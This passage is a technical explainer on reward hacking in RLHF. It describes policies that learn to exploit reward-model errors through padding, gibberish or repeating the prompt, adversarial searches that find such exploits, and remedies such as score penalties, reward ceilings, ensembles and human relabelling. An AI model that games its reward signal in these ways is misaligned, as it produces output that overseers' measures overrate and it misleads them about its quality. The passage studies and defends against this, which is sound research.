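Low variance slows a policy's improvement, whereas over-optimisation leads the policy to produce responses that the reward model overrates. Longer training can make up for slow learning, but it also gives the policy more time to exploit the reward model's errors. In the same experiments, policies trained with ordinary reward models improved quickly, then levelled off sooner and could get worse.

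Low accuracy is still a warning sign. Razin and colleagues also trained policies with four public reward models. The model with the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4, had the highest variance, and its own scores rose the most during training, but the gold score did not rise more than it did with the other models.

### Judging the trained policy's own responses

A reward model's measured accuracy can depend on where the test pairs come from. One of Razin and colleagues' five ordinary reward models had learned only from the existing responses in UltraFeedback. It ranked 76% of pairs of such responses correctly, but only 59% of pairs sampled from the initial policy. Reward models with this pattern were less effective for training policies and tended to cause over-optimisation. Wen and colleagues, by contrast, found no consistent benefit from testing on the initial policy's responses. The random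 label mistakes in their study probably made scores less accurate by about the same amount for every model's responses, which would explain the difference.

But the initial policy's responses are also fixed before training. The direct way to find the errors that optimisation has exploited is to sample responses from the trained policy and ask people to judge them. This takes few responses, because training has made the kind that the reward model overrates common. If that kind makes up 5% of the trained policy's output, 59 responses give a 95% chance of including at least one. If it had a probability of one in a million before training, a developer would have needed about three million responses from the initial policy for the same chance.

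If every response from the trained policy contains 50 reassuring phrases, comparing these responses with one another won't show that 50 is too many. Labellers should therefore compare them with the initial model's responses to the same prompts. If the reward model predicts that people will prefer the trained policy's response 95% of the time, but they prefer it only 40% of the time, its scores for the trained policy's responses are too high.

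Such judgements reveal errors only after a training run has exploited them, and they apply only to the policy that run produced. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that evaluating a reward model through a trained policy is noisy and expensive, and that the result depends on choices such as the training algorithm. It also points out that human approval is both the training signal and the test, so the two can fail together. If labellers prefer confident inventions to admissions of ignorance, they will approve of a policy that has learned to invent things, and only checking its answers against the facts would expose the error.

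## What can supply the missing anchor, and how far does each remedy reach?

An anchor is anything in the data or the training loss that fixes the level of a score, rather than only its difference from another score. Pairwise labels don't anchor the score of a response that no chain of comparisons connects to familiar responses. Some remedies add evidence about such responses, while others leave the scores unreliable but limit how much a policy can gain from them.

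### Centring the scores

The simplest anchor is a convention, such as Eisenstein and colleagues' penalty on (r_w + r_l)². This penalty depends only on the sum of a pair's two scores, so the labels still determine the gap between them.

In the example of four answers, where A beats B by one point and C beats D by two, this penalty also gives the unknown constant k a value. A and B end up at 0.5 and −0.5, and C and D at 1 and −1, which corresponds to k = −0.5. But this value rests on the assumption that every pair has the same average quality. C and D would still score 1 and −1 if both were excellent or both were terrible.

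Hong and colleagues use a looser version. For a batch of B training pairs, they add

λ × [(1/2B) × Σ (r_w + r_l)]²

to the Bradley–Terry loss, where the sum runs over the pairs in the batch and λ sets the penalty's weight. The expression in square brackets is the average of all 2B scores. Hong and colleagues describe this as a penalty on outliers, and the gradient they give for each response is proportional to that response's own score. The formula has a different gradient, which is proportional to the batch average and so is the same for every response. A pair with scores of 50 and −50 adds nothing to the penalty.

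The penalty still had clear effects. The table shows the accuracy of reward models with 8 billion parameters on RM-Bench, a benchmark of response pairs at three levels of difficulty.

| λ | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.0001 | 47.9% | 74.3% | 87.4% | 69.9% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

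The model gained on pairs with subtle differences and lost about as much on easy ones. That may still be an improvement, because the benchmark's creators found that accuracy on hard pairs best predicted a policy's quality, while accuracy on easy pairs hardly predicted it. Hong and colleagues then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with λ = 0.001. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 judges responses and the result is adjusted for length, was 9.02%, compared with 8.41% without the penalty. The paper's headline 7% is the relative improvement. The average response length fell from 2,180 to 1,337. The reason is unclear, because the formula doesn't include length.

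Both penalties apply only to the responses in the training pairs, so the score of a response unlike them, such as a page of semicolons, still depends on how the network extrapolates.

### Putting a ceiling on the reward

A developer can also leave the reward model alone and change the reward that the policy receives. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, train the policy on

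σ(r − r_ref),

where r is the score of the policy's response and r_ref is the score of a reference response that the initial model wrote to the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is the predicted probability that people prefer the policy's response to the reference. Subtracting r_ref cancels any offset that depends only on the prompt, and σ keeps the reward between 0 and 1.

A ceiling on the reward limits the gain from an error but doesn't correct the ranking. In the linear model, 50 reassuring phrases add 9.5 points, so an answer that otherwise equals the reference receives a reward of 0.9999. An answer that people really would prefer to the reference 90% of the time receives 0.9. The padded answer still ranks higher, but its advantage is 0.1 instead of the 7.3 points it would have without the ceiling.

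The same function also limits the penalty for very bad responses, which can be harmful. Suppose a change to the policy makes nine responses out of ten better than the reference by one point and the tenth worse by ten points. The average score falls by 0.1, so training on the raw scores would discourage the change. But the average of σ(r − r_ref) rises from 0.5 to 0.66, so training on that would encourage it.

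Fu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma policy with PPO for one epoch against a reward model with about 70% held-out accuracy. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, then compared the trained policy's responses with the initial model's.

| Reward for the policy | Win rate against the initial model, adjusted for length |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of its running mean | 0.0% |
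| Score from a model that averages the weights of five reward models | 60.7% |
| Score rescaled using its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| σ(r − r_ref) | 70.8% |

Clipping failed even though it also limits the reward. Its limits rise with the running mean, which may be why.

The formula for the ideal policy can't explain the success of σ(r − r_ref). With the KL coefficient of 0.005 that Fu and colleagues used, a one-in-a-million kind of response would need a lead of only 0.28 points to make up half of the ideal policy's output, compared with 0.07 for raw scores. The ceiling therefore adds little protection. Fu and colleagues instead attribute much of the benefit to the training process. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict future rewards, and very large rewards make its predictions unstable. Consistent with this, the ceiling helped less with GRPO, an algorithm without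 a critic.

The ceiling mainly kept good policies from deteriorating. The best checkpoint from a run with the ceiling was not much better than the best from a run without it. The benefit was less evident on Qwen3-4B, where training on raw scores didn't cause a collapse either.

### Ratings as well as comparisons

Ratings fix the level of a score directly, but good ratings are harder to collect than comparisons. Zhang and colleagues found that leading defences against reward hacking perform poorly on unfamiliar data. They therefore train one network on both kinds of data, with two heads that share a hidden state. One head produces the usual score and learns from pairs through the Bradley–Terry loss. The other predicts people's ratings of attributes such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity, and learns through squared error.

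On prompts from the same dataset as the training pairs, the gold score rose slowly and then fell during PPO with an ordinary reward model, but kept rising with the joint model. With the joint model, it also kept rising on prompts from a different dataset, both in PPO and in best-of-n up to n = 405, whereas two earlier remedies each failed one of these tests. Joint training raised the average RewardBench score of a 2-billion-parameter model from 68.2 to 72.8 with 400,000 pairs, and from 64.2 to 71.0 with 40,000. These experiments included unfamiliar prompts but did not deliberately test extreme responses.

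The ratings more likely helped by improving the features that both heads use than by supplying a fixed level. Policies trained on the pairwise head's score alone did about as well as those trained on the average of both heads, even though the ratings don't set the level of the pairwise score.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that if ratings and preferences are positively related, the average predicted rating is at least c times the pairwise score, minus a constant ε. This would stop a response with poor predicted ratings from getting a very high pairwise score. But any two bounded scores satisfy such an inequality if ε is large enough, so the guarantee is useful only when ε is small. The guarantee also applies to predicted ratings, which can be wrong for the same unfamiliar response.

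The joint model still has to extrapolate. Even if people's ratings of responses with 0 to 3 reassuring phrases exactly matched those responses' value to readers, the best-fitting line would again predict about 9.5 for a response with 50.

Rating several attributes can discourage a policy from sacrificing one for another, but only among attributes that someone thought to rate. Even then it may not work. Fu and colleagues tested ODIN, which learns separate scores for length and quality and trains the policy only on the quality score. The policy's win rate was 0%, and its responses were four times as long as the initial model's.

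### Adding responses that are known to be bad

Some comparisons have such an obvious winner that no labeller is needed. An answer about tax law is a bad answer to a question about wine stains, so a developer can add it to the data as a rejected response. A 2024 method called RRM adds such pairs, and Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, found it a strong competitor to their own method. The new pairs connect relevant answers with irrelevant ones, which importance weighting can't do because it only reweights existing pairs. But the added responses come from the same dataset, so on average they contain as many reassuring phrases as the preferred answers and provide no evidence about responses with 50 of them.

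Bukharin and colleagues search for bad responses outside the data. They rescale the scores of two reward models, R₁ and R₂, to have the same mean and spread, then train an adversarial policy to maximise R₁ − λR₂, with λ between 8 and 12. The policy receives this reward only for responses whose R₁ score is above the initial model's average. The researchers keep responses for which the two scores differ by an unusually large amount. Each becomes the rejected response in a new pair, with one of the initial model's better answers as the chosen response.

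The search worked on three leading public reward models. Human judges agreed that the adversarial response was worse in 79% to 100% of the pairs, depending on the reward model. A 27-billion-parameter Skywork model gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt. Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter Nemotron gave high scores to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and its 340-billion-parameter version gave them to text without punctuation.

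To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 adversarial pairs to its training data, retrained it from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded. Policies trained against the repaired model kept improving on the initial model for two to three times as many steps as usual, although their peak quality rose only slightly. The RewardBench score went from 83.3 to 84.0, so a developer who looked only at the benchmark would have missed most of the improvement. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

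Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the policies worse, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to too little variety among the adversarial responses. The linear model illustrates a related problem. If a developer with 100,000 pairs adds 1,000 more in which an ordinary answer beats one with 50 reassuring phrases, the best-fitting bonus per phrase falls from 0.19 to about −0.02. This stops the model from favouring 50 phrases, but also from rewarding the first three, which readers like.

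A neural network can learn a bend instead of a straight line. But the new pairs don't determine where the bend should be, because none of the compared answers has between 4 and 49 phrases. A score that peaks at 25 phrases could fit every label, even though readers would find 25 phrases more than six points worse than none.

The method in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) needs only one reward model. To find bad responses with high scores, it uses a language model trained on reversed preferences. At each step, the language model proposes its most likely next tokens, and the method picks the one that maximises the sum of the reward model's score for the text so far and a fluency bonus. A similar search finds good responses with low scores. The method applies both searches to the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss and keeps the variants that the reward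 model ranks wrongly.

This enlarged one dataset from 42,537 to 46,790 pairs, whereas RRM enlarged it to 340,296. The resulting reward models generally lost less accuracy when another language model padded the test responses or repeated and misspelled harmful words in them, though they did slightly worse when it capitalised those words. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on another, but each test set had 512 pairs, so these drops could be due to chance.

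A search that uses one reward model can find errors that two models would share. But it relies on the reversed language model to write bad responses, just as Bukharin and colleagues rely on disagreement to identify them. Neither method has people label the new pairs, so a good response could enter the data as rejected. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest adding a round of human labels and acknowledge that no such search is likely to generate every failure.

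### Asking people about the new responses

Human comparisons of the current policy's responses with the initial model's can repair a reward model as well as test it. They connect any new kind of response the policy has begun to produce with the familiar ones, just as comparing A with C would determine k. Estimating the difference in score between the new kind and the familiar ones takes few labels. If people prefer the new kind 30% of the time, 200 comparisons give the difference with a standard error of about 0.15.

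Most of the cost comes from repeating the process, because the next policy may move to yet another kind of response. In Bukharin and colleagues' experiments with 8-billion-parameter models, training a reward model took 32 GPU-hours and training a policy took 192, so each full round would take 224 GPU-hours plus the labelling. At three minutes per pair, labelling 1,000 pairs takes 50 hours. A large company can afford this, and Anthropic's researchers worked this way in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, updating their reward models and policies about once a week with new human labels.

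Frequent short rounds of training and labelling also produce more useful labels than occasional long ones. If the policy's answers contain 50 reassuring phrases by the time anyone compares them, the labels will show that 50 is too many but not how many would be right. If people compare answers with around six, the labels can show that further phrases have stopped helping.

Unlabelled responses cost much less than labelled ones, but they are a poor substitute. Wu and Choudhury's method trains a reward model so that its hidden states for old and new text are hard to tell apart. They trained on ratings of short fragments of argument and tested on long student essays. The correlation with people's ratings was 0.52 with ordinary training, 0.58 with their method and 0.86 for a model trained on labelled essays. Their method could even be harmful when a policy exploits the reward model. If answers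 with 50 reassuring phrases had the same hidden states as ordinary answers, the reward model couldn't learn to score them differently.

### Using disagreement between reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained from different random seeds or on different samples of the data. A developer can reward the policy with the average of their scores, the lowest score, or the average minus some multiple of the standard deviation. The last two are forms of pessimism because they lower the reward where the models disagree.

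Subtracting the standard deviation of the models' scores works when their errors differ. For example, each model's weight on a feature that never varied within a training pair depends on that weight's random initial value, so the subtraction would remove much of the undeserved gain from that feature.

Subtracting a penalty for disagreement between reward models doesn't work when the models share an error. If several linear models each learned the bonus for reassuring phrases from a separate set of 100,000 comparisons, they would all make nearly the same enormous error on a response with 50 such phrases. Subtracting one standard deviation of their scores would reduce the response's score only from 9.5 to 9.3.

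Bukharin and colleagues measured how well disagreement between two reward models predicted gold scores. The correlation was only −0.05 on ordinary responses from the initial model, but −0.70 on adversarial responses. They conclude that penalizing disagreement mostly adds noise during normal training, but very strong disagreement is a useful warning. The −0.70 probably overstates how well disagreement would detect naturally arising errors, because the search for adversarial responses selected those that one model scored high and the other scored low. It would rarely have included responses that both models overrated.

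According to Bukharin and colleagues, earlier studies, including one by Eisenstein and colleagues, show that ensembles slow reward hacking but don't prevent it. When Fu and colleagues averaged the weights of five models, the win rate was 60.7% instead of 0.1%, which suggests that many of the errors in their setting differed between models. The five models had different seeds and learning rates but the same base model. Errors from the preference data or from pretraining would probably have survived the averaging.

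Rashidinejad and Tian propose a form of pessimism that doesn't need several reward models. Their method optimises a policy against unfavourable reward functions that remain plausible given the comparisons. It replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output, and gradually adjusts the preference labels so that untrustworthy comparisons affect the policy less. It beat DPO by up to 13.0 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 11.5 on Arena-Hard, both benchmarks of chat responses. They prove that the resulting policy can compete with the best policy that the data cover well, but the guarantee doesn't extend to the best response if it is missing from the data.

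### Keeping the policy near familiar responses

A stronger KL penalty can help without any change to the reward model. When Fu and colleagues raised the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1, the reward model's average score fell and the win rate improved. But the KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio, so a rare kind of response can still become common with only a small penalty.

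The χ² (chi-squared) divergence grows much faster. It equals the average of w² over the reference model's responses, minus 1, where w is the ratio π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x). If the preference data come from the reference model, that average is the square of the coverage coefficient C, so a χ² penalty directly limits how much the policy can magnify the reward model's training error.

Huang and colleagues used this idea in χPO, a 2024 variant of DPO. As Rashidinejad and Tian describe it, χPO replaces log w in the DPO formula with w + log w. Under the corresponding ideal policy, a response's probability eventually grows in proportion to its score instead of exponentially. With β = 0.05, a kind of response that initially makes up one in a million outputs would need a score lead of about 25,000 points to make up half of them, compared with 0.69 under a KL penalty alone.

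This protection depends on where the preference data came from. χPO can fail in Rashidinejad and Tian's example of three responses, where a bad one appears in only one comparison. If the initial model produces all three equally often, as in their illustration, none can become more than three times as probable as it was. The χ² divergence then never exceeds 2, and the penalty has little effect. Their result doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues' guarantee, which assumes that the initial model produced the compared responses. But many developers use public datasets whose responses came from other models.

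Stopping training early can also keep a policy close to the initial model. Fu and colleagues suggest stopping when the average of σ(r − r_ref) levels off, because in their experiments the policy's win rate was still high at that point. This rule requires nothing extra, but it relies on the reward model's own scores, and the average must level off as it approaches 1 whether or not people like the responses.

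Fresh human labels would make a better stopping rule. If people judge about 180 pairs at each of two checkpoints, a fall in the win rate from 70% to 60% is two standard errors. Ten checkpoints would then take 1,800 comparisons, far fewer than the 100,000 in a typical training set. The developer can use these labels to pick the best checkpoint so far, but can't improve on it without also using them to retrain the reward model.

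### Real and false leads

Limiting the score or the policy has a drawback that adding evidence avoids. Suppose a kind of response has a probability of one in a million under the reference model, and the reward model scores it one point above everything else. That lead may be real, or people may actually find these responses one point worse. The table shows how common these responses would be under the ideal policy in each case, with β = 0.05 unless stated otherwise.

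| Remedy | Share if the lead is false | Share if the lead is real |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty only | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| KL penalty with β doubled to 0.1 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| KL penalty with σ(r − r_ref) as the reward | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| KL and χ² penalties | 0.002% | 0.002% |
| KL penalty, after human comparisons have shown the true gap | practically 0% | 99.8% |

Only the human comparisons produce different results in the two columns. The limits in the middle rows suppress an excellent new kind of response as strongly as a terrible one. Automatic adversarial labels can have the same problem. If the search picked out this kind of response, they would push the share towards zero whether the response is excellent or terrible.

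But people can only compare responses that the policy produces. With the KL and χ² penalties, a sample of 1,000 responses would have about a 2% chance of containing any of the new kind, so the developer would probably never find out whether the lead was real. With β doubled, the same sample would contain about 22 of them, enough for people to notice and start comparing. About 98% of the policy's output would still be familiar.
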